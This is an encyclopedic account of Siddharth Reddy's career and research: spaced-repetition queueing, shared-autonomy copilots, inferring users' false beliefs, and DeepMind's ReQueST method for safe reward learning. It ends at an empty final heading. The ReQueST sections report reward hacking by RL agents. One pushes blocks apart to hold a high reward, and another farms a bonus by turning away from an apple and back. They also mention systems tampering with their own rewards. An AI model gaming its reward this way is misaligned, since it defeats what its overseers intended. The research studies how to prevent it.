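# Siddharth Reddy: education, career and research on human-in-the-loop learning

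## Education and career, from Cornell to Berkeley and DeepMind

Siddharth Reddy is a computer scientist who has published research on human-in-the-loop learning, in which a person's actions or feedback shape a machine learning system during its training or use. He began his research as an undergraduate at Cornell University, working on software that helps people memorise facts. He received a PhD in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022, advised by Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine. His doctoral research was mainly on assisting people who control machines such as drones. During his doctorate he also worked with researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, on how an automated agent can learn what a person wants without first doing something dangerous.

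Other people publish under the same name, but two online sources connect the stages of this career. One GitHub account holds the code for the Cornell flashcard model, the Berkeley work on shared control and the DeepMind paper. The *Siddharth Reddy* page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists papers from all three places under a single author.

### Cornell and the flashcard problem

In his doctoral dissertation, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), Reddy thanks three undergraduate research advisers at Cornell: Thorsten Joachims (computer science), Igor Labutov (electrical and computer engineering) and Siddhartha Banerjee (operations research). He also thanks Chaitanya Ekanadham and Kevin Wilson, who mentored him during summer internships at Knewton, an adaptive-learning company, and credits all five with introducing him to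 computer science research. The university's Presidential Research Scholars programme partly funded his Cornell papers, which came out in 2016 and all deal with how software should decide what a student sees next.

The larger project was about flashcards. Since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work of 1885, psychologists have linked recall to how often and how recently a person has seen an item, and they broadly agree that spreading reviews over time works better than cramming. Programs such as Anki and Mnemosyne apply this idea, which is called spaced repetition. Because a learner's time is limited, studying new cards leaves less time to review old ones. Learners who add too many new cards forget old ones before the next review, but they learn little if they add too few. Reddy, Labutov and colleagues (2016), in *Unbounded Human Learning*, observed that existing programs set this balance by rules of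 thumb, and tried to derive it mathematically.

They worked on the Leitner system, a method from 1970 that needs only a row of card decks. A new card goes into deck 1. If the learner recalls it at the next review, it moves up one deck; if not, it moves down one, or stays put if it is already in deck 1. Once the learner recalls a card from the last deck, it counts as mastered and leaves the system.

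To model this, the team first needed a formula for forgetting, and they took a version of Ebbinghaus's exponential curve:

P(recall) = exp(−θ · d / s)

Here θ is the difficulty of the card, d the time since its last review and s the strength of the memory. The team tested several measures of s on a sample of 859,591 reviews from Mnemosyne logs, in which 2,742 users had graded their own recall. The number of the card's deck predicted recall best. A count of past reviews did less well, but better than a constant. If θ is 0.1 per day, for instance, a card last reviewed five days ago has a 61 per cent chance of recall if it is in deck 1 and a 90 per cent chance if it is in deck 5.

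The curve predicted recall about as well as the Rasch model, a standard psychometric formula that compares a person's ability with an item's difficulty. But the Rasch model has no term for time, and a scheduler must account for how recall declines with delay.

The team then treated the decks as queues, in the sense in which engineers study queues at a telephone exchange or a web server. The cards are jobs, each deck is a waiting line, and the learner is the server, who can get through at most U cards per second. The scheduler divides this budget between new cards, which enter at a rate λ_ext, and reviews of each deck k, which happen at a rate μ_k:

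λ_ext + μ_1 + μ_2 + … + μ_n ≤ U

The aim is to make mastered cards leave the last deck at the highest possible rate. Waiting doesn't change a job in an ordinary queue, but the longer a flashcard waits, the more likely the learner is to forget it. A forgotten card drops back to a lower deck, where it lengthens the wait for the cards behind it. Past a certain rate of new cards, longer waits and more forgetting reinforce each other, so deck 1 grows without limit and the rate of mastery falls towards zero. Reddy and colleagues call this sudden change a phase transition, a term from physics.

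In this form the model is easy to simulate and hard to optimise, because the chance of recall shifts with every card's exact wait. The team therefore replaced the exact waits with an average. Suppose that cards reach deck k at a rate λ_k, and that the deck behaves like the simplest kind of random queue. The wait then follows an exponential distribution with rate μ_k − λ_k, and averaging the forgetting curve over that distribution (with s = k) gives the chance of recall from deck k:

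P_k = (μ_k − λ_k) / (μ_k − λ_k + θ/k)

Recall is nearly certain when cards are reviewed much faster than they arrive, and it falls to zero as the arrival rate approaches the review rate. This formula turns the search for the best schedule into a small optimisation problem that standard software can solve. In the resulting schedules, the learner spends more time on low decks than on high ones, and the gap between reviews of a card widens as it moves up, which fits psychological evidence for expanding intervals. The split of time across decks is roughly even for easy cards and favours the bottom decks for hard ones. Reddy and his co-authors acknowledge that they have no proof for the averaging step. In simulations, the approximation matched the exact model well only when new cards arrived slowly, and it tended to place the threshold somewhat too low.

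To test whether real learners had the same limit, the team recruited 331 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each of them a dollar to spend 15 minutes learning Japanese words or signs from American Sign Language. Different participants got new cards at different rates, from 0.002 per second, or about two per session, to 0.19 per second. The average participant got through only about 0.19 cards per second, including reviews, so the top rate left almost no time for review. The sessions produced 77,034 reviews. The results closely followed the simulated curve. As the rate of new cards increased, the number of mastered cards rose, peaked and then dropped, while more and more cards stayed in deck 1.

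That is good evidence for the queueing model, although the team estimated θ and U from the same sessions, which made a close fit more likely. The experiment doesn't show whether the optimised schedule teaches people more than the old rules of thumb, which is what a software designer would most want to know. It had no rival schedule for comparison, and every participant's decks used fixed review rates that only roughly followed the optimum, because nobody could know θ and U in advance. Fifteen minutes is also a poor substitute for the months of language learning that the model describes.

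In *Latent Skill Embedding for Personalized Lesson Sequence Recommendation*, Reddy, Labutov and Joachims (2016) moved from studying single cards to studying the order in which an online course should present whole lessons. Their model gives each student a set of skill levels. Each completed lesson raises these levels, but by less if the student lacks the prerequisites. On Knewton's records of college students, the model predicted test results about as well as the standard models. Where students had taken different routes to the same test, those on the route the model ranked higher generally did better. This comparison relied on matching similar students after the fact, not on a trial.

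### The move to Berkeley and to reinforcement learning

Reddy met Dragan and Levine in March 2017, at the visit days of Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer sciences department. His dissertation says he was new to robotics and reinforcement learning at the time. They described a project on shared autonomy, in which a person and an automated assistant control a machine together, and Reddy recalls being "100% certain" that he had to come and work with them.

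Reinforcement learning (RL) means training an agent, usually a piece of software, by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In the flashcard problem, the state is how well a student currently remembers each card, and an action is the choice of the next card to show. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, so a flashcard scheduler is a policy. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and the action. In this example, it consists of the forgetting curve and the rules for moving cards between decks. An agent with a dynamics model can work out the likely consequences of an action before taking it, instead of having to try it and see what reward follows.

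The agent also needs a reward function, a rule that scores how good each step of its behaviour is. Awarding a point each time the student recalls a card would be a bad rule, because the agent could collect points for ever by repeating the same easy card. Counting mastered cards would be better, but it would still treat a word the student badly needs and one she will never use as equal. For many tasks nobody can write down a reward function that captures what a person wants, but a system can learn an estimate of it, called a reward model, from the person's feedback.

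At Berkeley, Reddy continued to work on the subject he had studied at Cornell. He wrote a 2017 paper with Levine and Dragan, *Accelerating Human Learning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and the accompanying code for training and testing review schedules is on GitHub. "Deep" refers to the use of neural networks with many layers.

In shared autonomy, unlike with flashcards, the person is also at the controls, so the software has to work out what the person is trying to do. Reddy (2018) explained the problem in *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning*, a post on the robotics site Robohub, using the example of a pilot who flies a drone remotely through its onboard camera. Unfamiliar flight dynamics, difficult terrain and a slow network connection make the drone hard to fly. An autonomous drone could take over if the task were clear and the software could observe everything relevant,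 but often only the pilot knows where the drone is supposed to go. In human-in-the-loop learning, the assistant might use the pilot's joystick movements as evidence about the goal, treat the pilot's verdict on each flight as a reward, and adjust its policy to match. The drawback is that a person must sit through the training, and a human pilot will lose patience long before the thousand crashes that a simulated agent can go through overnight.

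### DeepMind, the dissertation and later work

Reddy's first results on shared autonomy appeared in 2018 at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems. A paper on people's mistaken beliefs about the machines they control followed that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. He also contributed the presentation *Learning Deep Sensorimotor Policies for Shared Autonomy* (2018) to a meeting of lead researchers in the National Robotics Initiative, a US research programme. The chip maker NVIDIA named him one of its ten graduate fellows for 2019 and said it had received a record number of applications.

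His work with DeepMind led to *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, which first appeared on 5 December 2019. Reddy wrote the paper with Dragan, Levine and two DeepMind researchers, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), trains a reward model by asking a person to judge hypothetical behaviour before the agent acts in the world. Eight days later, in a post on DeepMind's website titled *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) gave everyday examples of actions an agent should be able to recognise as bad without trying them, such as driving a robot into a ditch or writing an embarrassing email to one's boss.

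Leike later sat on Reddy's dissertation committee with Gopala Krishna Anumanchipalli and the co-chairs, Dragan and Levine. The dissertation, which Reddy submitted in spring 2022, does not include ReQueST. Its three main chapters are about helping people control machines, by changing either what the people see or what the machine does with their commands. Besides the NVIDIA fellowship, Reddy had a first-year fellowship from his department and support from the National Science Foundation, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research and Berkeley DeepDrive, a research centre for automated driving.

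Papers by Reddy and the Berkeley group continued to appear after his doctorate. In *Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2023) presented an interface that learns from recordings of earlier use before a person trains it further. The paper lists Reddy's affiliation as Berkeley, but this is weak evidence of where he was in 2023, since authors commonly keep the affiliation under which they did the work. The April 2024 version of dblp lists no later paper by him, and his GitHub profile names no employer. The documented record of his career ends with the 2023 paper, and any post he has held since the doctorate is unconfirmed.

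## Helping people control machines when their beliefs are wrong

Reddy's dissertation is about people who know what they want a machine to do but steer it badly. For example, an operator searching for a herd of animals with a camera drone judges from the image where the drone is and how many animals are nearby, and moves the joystick accordingly. Earlier assistance systems mostly treated bad moves as random slips, so they could infer the goal from the pattern of moves and finish the task themselves. If the operator errs in the same direction every time, they then infer the wrong goal.

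Cognitive scientists are still cataloguing human biases, and Reddy considered it infeasible to build all of them into one model. He assumed instead that people choose sensible actions for the world as they believe it to be. A driver who skids on an icy road may have braked correctly for a dry one. False beliefs can enter at two points: people can misjudge the current state of the world, and they can mispredict what their actions will do to it. The dissertation combines both in a formula for the probability that a person takes the action a_t at time t:

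p(a_t | o_0:t, a_0:t−1; θ, φ) = ∫ [exp Q(s_t, a_t) / Σ_a exp Q(s_t, a)] · b_θ(s_t | o_0:t, a_0:t−1) ds_t

Here o_0:t stands for everything the person has observed up to time t, and a_0:t−1 for the person's earlier actions. The term b_θ is the person's belief, which gives a probability for each possible state s_t in the light of those observations and actions. Q(s_t, a) is roughly the total reward that the person expects from taking action a in state s_t and acting sensibly afterwards. The fraction turns these values into probabilities, by dividing the exponential (exp) of the chosen action's value by the sum (Σ) of the exponentials for all available actions. If one of two actions is worth a point more than the other, the person picks it about 2.7 times as often. The integral (∫) averages the result over all the states in which the person might believe the world to be. The values come from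 a second equation:

Q(s_t, a_t) = E[R(s_t, a_t, s′) + γ · log Σ_a′ exp Q(s′, a′)], with s′ drawn from T_φ(· | s_t, a_t)

R is the person's reward function, s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. T_φ is the internal dynamics model, which is the person's belief about how actions change the world, and E is an average over the next states T_φ predicts. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the log Σ exp term is a smoothed version of the value of the best next action. θ and φ are adjustable numbers in the two sets of beliefs. Fitting them to recordings of a person's behaviour gives an estimate of what that person believes.

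### A copilot without a model of the pilot

The earliest of the dissertation's three studies does not use these equations. When Reddy and his advisers presented it in 2018, shared-autonomy systems usually needed to be given a dynamics model of the machine, a list of the user's possible goals, and a model of how the user would pursue each one in advance. The team replaced all three with a "copilot", a neural network that uses reinforcement learning to learn which actions turn out well when the user gives a particular command.

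Most of the experiments used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires two side thrusters and a main engine to set a falling spacecraft down between two flags. The copilot received the craft's position, speed and angle, but not the position of the flags, which changed from game to game and which only the pilot could see. The network therefore took the pilot's current command as an extra input, and in training it could pick up the connection between commands and landing sites. Its reward had two parts:

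R = R_general + R_feedback

Programmers write R_general in advance. In Lunar Lander it penalises speed and tilt, which are dangerous wherever the pilot wants to land. R_feedback depends on what the user wants, and the user only has to indicate at the end of each attempt whether it succeeded. Because R_general scores every moment of flight, the copilot could learn the basics in simulation before a person spent time training it. The network updated only between attempts, since updates during play could have made the controls lag.

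A copilot that always took the action with the highest Q value would often ignore the pilot, and people steer worse when they cannot see the effects of their own commands. The team's rule keeps as close to the pilot's command as it can without accepting a much worse action. It first subtracts the lowest Q value from all the others, which gives adjusted values Q′ that start at zero. An action a is acceptable if

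Q′(s, a) ≥ (1 − α) · Q′(s, a*)

where s is the copilot's input, a* is the best action and α, between 0 and 1, is the tolerance. The copilot then executes the acceptable action that has the most settings in common with the pilot's command. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the craft is falling fast and the pilot steers left but leaves the main engine off:

| Steering, main engine | Q | Q′ | Acceptable at α = 0.6 | Settings shared with the command |
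|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, on | 8 | 10 | yes | 0 |
| left, on | 6 | 8 | yes | 1 |
| right, on | 3 | 5 | yes | 0 |
| none, off | 1 | 3 | no | 1 |
| left, off (the command) | 0 | 2 | no | 2 |
| right, off | −2 | 0 | no | 1 |

At α = 0.6, an action needs an adjusted value of at least 0.4 × 10 = 4 for the copilot to execute it. The pilot's command has a value of only 2, so the copilot overrides it and executes "left, on", which keeps the pilot's steering and turns on the main engine. At α = 0.9, the threshold would drop to 1 and the copilot would execute the pilot's command. At α = 0 the copilot would always take the best action, and at α = 1 it would never intervene.

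The team first paired the copilot with simulated pilots that had built-in faults. A pilot that was slow to change its actions landed successfully in 15 per cent of games alone and 29 per cent with the copilot, while its crash rate fell from 75 to 19 per cent. The copilot by itself landed successfully only 3 per cent of the time, because it had no information about where to go. An optimal pilot without help landed successfully 72 per cent of the time, so the copilot made up only part of the faulty pilot's shortfall.

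The evidence that the copilot adapts to individual pilots is mixed. One simulated pilot, which steered towards the flags but ignored gravity, succeeded in 46 per cent of games with a copilot trained on its own flying, and in at most 10 per cent with copilots trained in other ways. But the slow pilot did almost as well with a copilot trained without any pilot (29 per cent) as with one trained on its own flying (31 per cent).

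Twelve people then played 30 games with a copilot and 30 without, at α = 0.6. The researchers had strengthened the craft's legs because the standard game was too hard for people. All twelve landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The human–copilot teams landed more often than the copilot alone, but they also crashed more often. On a seven-point scale, players gave an average of 6.2 to the statement that the copilot helped them avoid crashing, but 3.9 to the statement that it helped them land before time ran out.

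The other human experiment used a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The pilot saw only the view from the drone's camera and had 30 seconds to land on a small pad with the camera facing a given object, such as a red chair. The copilot received the pad's location but not the target object. The four participants did better with the copilot (p < 0.01), but Reddy and his co-authors called the evidence mainly anecdotal. The experiment was also a weak test of the override rule, because the team set the tolerance to 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and to 0 otherwise. Control therefore switched between pilot and copilot, with pilots turning the camera towards the object and then letting the copilot fly to the pad.

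### Inferring what the pilot believes

The copilot corrects bad commands without modeling why the pilot gives them. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) looked for the reason in the pilot's internal model of the machine's dynamics. People tend to underestimate inertia, for example, and a pilot who does so will keep overshooting the target.

Programs normally learn a dynamics model from records of which state followed which action. Such records were no use here, because the team needed the outcomes that users had expected, not the ones that occurred. It recorded users' actions on tasks whose reward functions it already knew, and searched for an internal model T_φ that would have made those actions good choices. The search minimises a cost:

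cost = −Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) · Σ δ(s, a)²

The first term is a sum over the recorded actions. π(a | s) is the probability of the user's action a in state s, calculated from the Q values as in the dissertation's first formula, so this term is high when the model gives the user's actions low probability. The second term is a sum over states and actions. δ(s, a) is the gap between the two sides of the equation for Q, and keeping it small keeps the Q values consistent with the internal dynamics and the known rewards. The constant ρ sets the weight of the second term.

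With a single task, the search can settle on a useless answer, such as the belief that every action leads straight to the target, which would make anything the user did seem sensible. The team therefore collected behaviour on several tasks with different targets and required one set of beliefs to explain all of it. In one simulation, the user acted as if the arrow keys set an object's speed, when they actually set its acceleration, so the object swung back and forth around the target. The method recovered this false belief.

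Once the assistant has an internal model, it can try to carry out what the user meant to do. It calculates where the user's command a_h would lead if the user's beliefs were true, and executes the action whose real outcome comes closest:

a = argmin_a D_KL( T_φ(s′ | s, a_h) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

T_real is the true dynamics model. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and argmin gives the action that makes this divergence smallest. The assistant only needs information about which state the user expects next, not about the user's final goal.

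Twelve people played 45 games of Lunar Lander with this assistance and 45 without. The team described the players' beliefs about the game with seven physical settings, including engine power and game speed. The fitted model had a slower game speed than the real game, as if players expected weaker forces and slower motion. With assistance, players landed more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both), and made 84 actions a minute instead of 18. Average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7, while agreement with "My actions were carried out" did not change significantly. These ratings are consistent with the assistant changing people's commands to suit their intentions.

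However, the assistance may have helped simply by slowing the craft down. It cut average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower craft is easier to land whatever the player believes. The study did not test slowing the craft down on its own. Players with correct beliefs but slow reactions might also have behaved as if the game ran slowly. Nobody can observe a player's internal dynamics model directly, so Reddy and colleagues treated the success of the assistance as evidence that the fitted model was right. The results show that the assistance works in this game, but they are weaker evidence about what the players believed.

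### Changing what the user sees

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, dealt with mistaken beliefs about the current state of the world. Their method, assistive state estimation, leaves the user's commands alone and changes the display. Some car mirrors carry an engraved warning that objects may be closer than they appear. An assistant of this kind would alter the image instead, so that the driver's usual misjudgement produced the right distance. At each moment it chooses the observation õ_t to show by the rule

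õ_t = argmin_õ D_KL( b(s_t | o_0:t, a_0:t−1) ‖ b̂_H(s_t | õ_0:t−1, õ, a_0:t−1) )

The first distribution, b, is the assistant's estimate of the state, based on the true observations o and the user's past actions a. The second, b̂_H, is its prediction of what the user will believe after seeing the earlier displays õ_0:t−1 and then the candidate õ. The assistant shows the candidate that brings b̂_H closest to b. This requires a model of how the user forms beliefs, but not knowledge of the user's current task, because an accurate picture of the situation helps with almost any task.

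Twelve people tried the method on four tasks. In two of them the researchers imposed a known handicap:

- **Recognising digits.** Participants saw a handwritten digit one row of pixels at a time. The assistant chose the most informative rows first, and people recognised the digits much sooner than when the rows came from top to bottom. Compared with rows in random order the gain was small, with an average accuracy of 74.2 per cent against 71.7.
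- **Driving with a delay.** In a racing game, the picture repeatedly froze for five steps at a time. The assistant filled the gaps with predicted images, and people stayed on the road much better (p < 0.001).

In the other two tasks, the assistant had to learn the user's bias from their behaviour. One was a navigation game on a small grid, where players worked out their position from messages about nearby objects. The researchers left some objects off the players' maps. The assistant learned that players ignored messages about these objects, so it mentioned landmarks they knew instead. Players reached their goals faster with the assistant than without it (p < 0.01).

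The last task was a version of Lunar Lander in which players had to keep the craft level. The researchers faded its body into the background, so that players relied on a line showing its tilt. People notice a severe tilt but tend to miss a slight one until it is too late to correct. The assistant estimated each player's misjudgement and rotated the line beyond the true angle to compensate. For instance, if a player read every tilt as half its real size, the assistant would show a tilt of 5 degrees as 10. With the exaggerated line, players kept the craft more level (p < 0.05).

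An exaggerated line might also help by making people react sooner, without changing how accurately they judge the angle. Reddy and his co-authors could not test this because they could not directly measure a real player's beliefs. They could inspect the beliefs of a simulated user that navigated a house using spoken descriptions of nearby objects. In that experiment, the method made the user's beliefs about its position more accurate, and the success rate rose from 73 to 100 per cent.

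### How far the assumptions hold

Both methods for inferring beliefs require knowing what the user was trying to do in the training data. That is easy in a game with marked landing sites. In ordinary use, someone would have to ask the user after each attempt, turn the answer into a reward function and compute a near-optimal policy for it. The requirement is hard to drop because a strange action can come from a false belief or an unusual goal. Reddy and colleagues found that learning the internal dynamics without known rewards was usually too difficult, and they cited theoretical work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on how hard it is to infer a person's rationality and preferences together from behaviour alone.

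The samples were small and narrow. Apart from the quadrotor test, each study had twelve participants, mostly men, with an average age of 24 or 25. Every participant played both with and without help, which is more informative than splitting twelve people into two groups. In the navigation and tilt tasks, however, the fully trained assistant always came last because it needed data from the earlier games. Practice could therefore explain some of the improvement in those tasks, although scores stayed fairly flat before the assistance began and then improved sharply.

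The methods for inferring beliefs also treat those beliefs as fixed, but people adapt to an assistant. In the copilot study, nine of the twelve Lunar Lander players gave the highest rating to the statement that they played differently with the copilot. Reddy and colleagues reported that adaptation tended to improve performance in the perception tasks, but players of the tilt game had the assistant for only ten games of about ten seconds each. All of the studies were too short to show whether a pilot would learn over weeks to discount the exaggerated line, and whether an assistant that kept updating its model would then exaggerate it further.

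### Later methods and Reddy's next steps

Charles Schaff and Matthew Walter of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago built on the copilot study and criticised it in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020). They objected that many existing methods assume known goals, dynamics or a model of the human, or work only with discrete actions. Reddy's copilot needs none of that prior knowledge, but it chooses from a short list of discrete actions, such as engine on or engine off. Many real controls, like a throttle, vary continuously. Schaff and Walter also pointed out that the copilot must be retrained for each new task and needs the user's verdict after every attempt, which may be tiring or infeasible.

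Their alternative adds a correction a_r to the human's command a_h, and the machine executes a_h + a_r. They train the assistant to make the smallest corrections that still keep a general reward, such as one for not crashing, above a set level. This works with continuous controls and needs no feedback about the user's goal. The same assistant helped people land the craft and fly it to a target in mid-air. However, the assistant doesn't learn what a particular user wants, so the human has to make every decision about where to go. Someone also still has to write the general reward, as in Reddy's method.

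Researchers were still developing this approach in 2026. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a copilot that adds corrections to a person's commands as they control a robot remotely. The copilot trains in simulation with a stand-in for the human operator, which produces commands by looking up similar situations in real recordings. It then assists real people without further training, making the fine adjustments for alignment and contact with objects. This addresses the large amount of training data that Reddy's own method needed from human users, which he called a major weakness in 2018. His team had also trained its copilots in simulation first, but without a pilot.

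In the last chapter of his dissertation, Reddy named brain–computer interfaces as the most promising application of all three methods. The two that alter commands could help decode from brain activity what a patient is trying to do, and assistive state estimation could improve the feedback the patient receives, for example through touch. His other suggestion was AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A system that treats systematic mistakes as random noise can draw the wrong conclusions about what people want. The 2018 study of internal dynamics had shown this on a small scale, with a simulated user whose direction keys were scrambled. A standard algorithm that assumed the user intended each move learned the wrong reward function. When the researchers gave it the user's false beliefs about the keys, which they had inferred from other tasks with known goals, it learned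 an accurate one.

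## Learning what a person wants by asking about hypothetical behaviour

Unlike his work on pilots' beliefs, Reddy's project with DeepMind dealt with an unknown goal, which the system had to learn from a person's judgements. An RL agent normally learns that a ditch is bad by driving into it, a difficulty researchers call the safe exploration problem. Human feedback alone doesn't remove it. Leike and Reddy pointed out that existing methods asked people to judge recordings of the agent at work, so the agent still had to reach the ditch before anyone could label it.

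*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* addresses a hard case of learning what a person wants, in which the agent starts without knowing how its actions affect the environment, what earns reward or which states are unsafe. The user knows all the rewards and can recognise unsafe states, but answering questions takes time. The paper's method, ReQueST, therefore shows the user imagined behaviour, including accidents, and keeps the agent out of the real environment until its reward model predicts the user's answers well.

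### How ReQueST composes its questions

ReQueST starts with a dynamics model and a generative model, which produces plausible starting states. ReQueST learns both from existing recordings of, for example, random movements or careful demonstrations by an expert. If the states are images, another network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the dynamics model predicts the next list, and a decoder turns that prediction back into an image for the user.

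The program then composes a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, for the user to judge. It adjusts the trajectory step by step to make this sum as large as possible:

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

J(τ) scores how informative the user's answer is likely to be, and p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory according to the two models:

p(τ) = p(s_0) · Π_t p(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

The generative model gives the first factor, and the dynamics model gives the rest, which are multiplied together (Π). The constant λ sets how much weight realism gets. At λ = 0 the program may string together states that could never follow one another, while a very large λ restricts it to what the dynamics model predicts. Unrealistic trajectories can be more informative, but only if the user can still tell what they show.

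Ideally, J would measure how much the user's answer will improve the agent's later behaviour. Calculating that would mean retraining the system for every possible answer to every possible question, so ReQueST uses four cheaper substitutes:

| What the trajectory maximises | What it is meant to catch | Example from Car Racing, a video game |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the reward model | Behaviour whose reward is still in doubt | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
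| Predicted reward | Behaviour that the model overrates | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Predicted reward with the sign reversed | Unsafe states | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty | Situations unlike any the user has labelled | The car stays still |

The reward model is an ensemble of neural networks trained separately on the user's labels. Their predictions tend to be similar where labels are plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so the program measures uncertainty by how far the predictions lie from their average. The program chooses novelty queries without using predicted reward, so they can expose a mistake that all the networks share, which a measure of disagreement would miss.

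ReQueST uses queries with high predicted reward to guard against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through behaviour that the person doesn't want. An agent that maximises a flawed reward model tends to find behaviour whose reward the model overestimates. ReQueST searches for hypothetical examples of such behaviour first, and the user's labels correct the model before an agent can exploit the error.

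The user labels every step of the trajectory, and the networks train on the new labels before the program generates the next question. Once the user is satisfied with the reward model, the agent starts acting, using model-predictive control. It simulates many possible sequences of actions with the dynamics model, adds up the predicted rewards of each, carries out the beginning of the best one and then plans again. The agent can avoid an unsafe state it has never entered if the dynamics model predicts the state and the reward model scores it as bad.

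### The trap in the far corner

The simplest experiment takes place on a square with corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The agent must reach a goal region in the lower left and avoid a trap in the upper right. In training it starts at (0, 0), but in the test it starts at (1, 1), close to the trap. An agent that gathers its own training data finds the goal almost at once and has no reason to explore further, so the user never gets to label the trap.

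Suppose all the labels so far come from the lower left, and four networks estimate the chance that a point near (1, 1) is unsafe as 5, 30, 60 and 90 per cent (invented figures). An uncertainty query would show the user a path through that corner, and the user would label the points inside the trap as unsafe. Queries with low predicted reward would then return to the area and help locate the trap's boundary. Queries with high predicted reward would show where the model had overestimated the size of the goal region, an error the rival methods made and did not correct.

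Leike and Reddy compared ReQueST with two baselines adapted from earlier work, one using random trajectories and the other trajectories with high predicted reward. As labels accumulated, the ReQueST agent's crash rate in the test fell from about 90 per cent to zero, while the baselines still crashed in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of attempts. ReQueST's success rate fluctuated between about 60 and 80 per cent, and the baselines' stayed at zero. Since the ReQueST agent no longer crashed, its remaining failures must have been attempts in which it reached neither the trap nor the goal.

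A program simulated the users in these experiments and supplied the labels. For the navigation task, the researchers also wrote the dynamics model by hand and set λ to 0, so the task tested the choice of questions and not the learning of dynamics. Imagined jumps across the square did no harm there, because a label depended only on the agent's position. ReQueST had no advantage over the baselines when the agent started in its usual corner. It helped when the agent had to act in places it had not visited in training, and the researchers chose the test's starting point to create that situation.

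Car Racing was a harder test because the agent sees only images. It earns reward for each new patch of road and loses some for driving on grass. The system learned its dynamics model from recordings, and the researchers set λ to infinity, so imagined drives had to follow the model's predictions. ReQueST's reward peaked near 1,700, while both baselines stayed below 1,000.

The researchers also varied λ and left out different types of query. The best balance between realism and information differed between the two tasks, and how useful each query type was depended on the task and on how many labels the system already had. Someone applying ReQueST to a new problem would therefore have to tune it, and the experiments give no general rule for doing so.

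Leike and Reddy said the method's main limitation was that it needs good models of starting states and dynamics, which are hard to obtain for complex visual scenes. They had tested it only in simulations with fairly simple dynamics. The source of the recordings also matters, because a robot that gathers them by moving at random may drive into the ditch that the data is meant to help it avoid.

### Real people and three dimensions

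Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), a group that included Legg and Leike but not Reddy, addressed both problems in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. They replaced the simulated users with paid contractors and the 2D games with a 3D arena. The agent sees the arena in first person and has to eat three apples by walking up to them. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe.

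Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, told to see as much of it as possible without falling. Their 15,000 recordings trained the dynamics model. Judging imagined clips took only ten more hours of work. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve, called a reward sketch, that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the bottom of the scale near the edge. The first 500 sketches covered clips of random behaviour. The other 200 covered clips with high or low predicted reward, the only two of Reddy's four query types that the study used.

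The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent moving at random ate one and fell off in about half of its attempts. A conventional RL agent that received the true rewards learned to eat all three, but it fell more than 900 times in training even in the best case. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events in training, all of them slips by contractors recording the exploration data. Rahtz and colleagues then repeated the procedure without the recordings that contained slips, and the agent was about as safe as before. In this arena, at least, the dynamics model did not need examples of falls, because the contractors could mark the approach to the edge as bad.

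In another version of the arena, the conventional agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The agent learned to push them apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and barely attempted the task. The ReQueST agent, which took its rewards from the contractors' sketches, was the only agent able to do the task. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

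Reward hacking recurred because of a rule that the researchers had written themselves. The sketches rewarded closeness to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand in front of one for ever. To make the agent eat, the team added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, and turning back to do it again. ReQueST could not prevent this because it searched only for errors in the learned reward, and contractors' labels could not change a rule fixed in the code.

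The team also found it hard to tell when the reward model was ready, because its accuracy on sketches held back for testing poorly predicted how well the agent would perform. They chose the model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, and acknowledged that this would not be possible where mistakes are dangerous. They also couldn't rehearse whole episodes in the learned simulator, because its images blurred over long sequences and apples appeared and disappeared. Planning was slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines for an episode that lasts 15 seconds for a human player.

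Rahtz and colleagues argued that their results made ReQueST a plausible general solution to one version of the safe exploration problem, under certain conditions. People must be able to explore safely, which would be difficult in helicopter aerobatics. There should also be some warning before disaster. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its grip, although recordings of falling plastic cups might help. Finally, people must be able to recognise unsafe behaviour, which they may not be able to do if future systems interfere with their own rewards in ways nobody notices.

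### Cheaper questions

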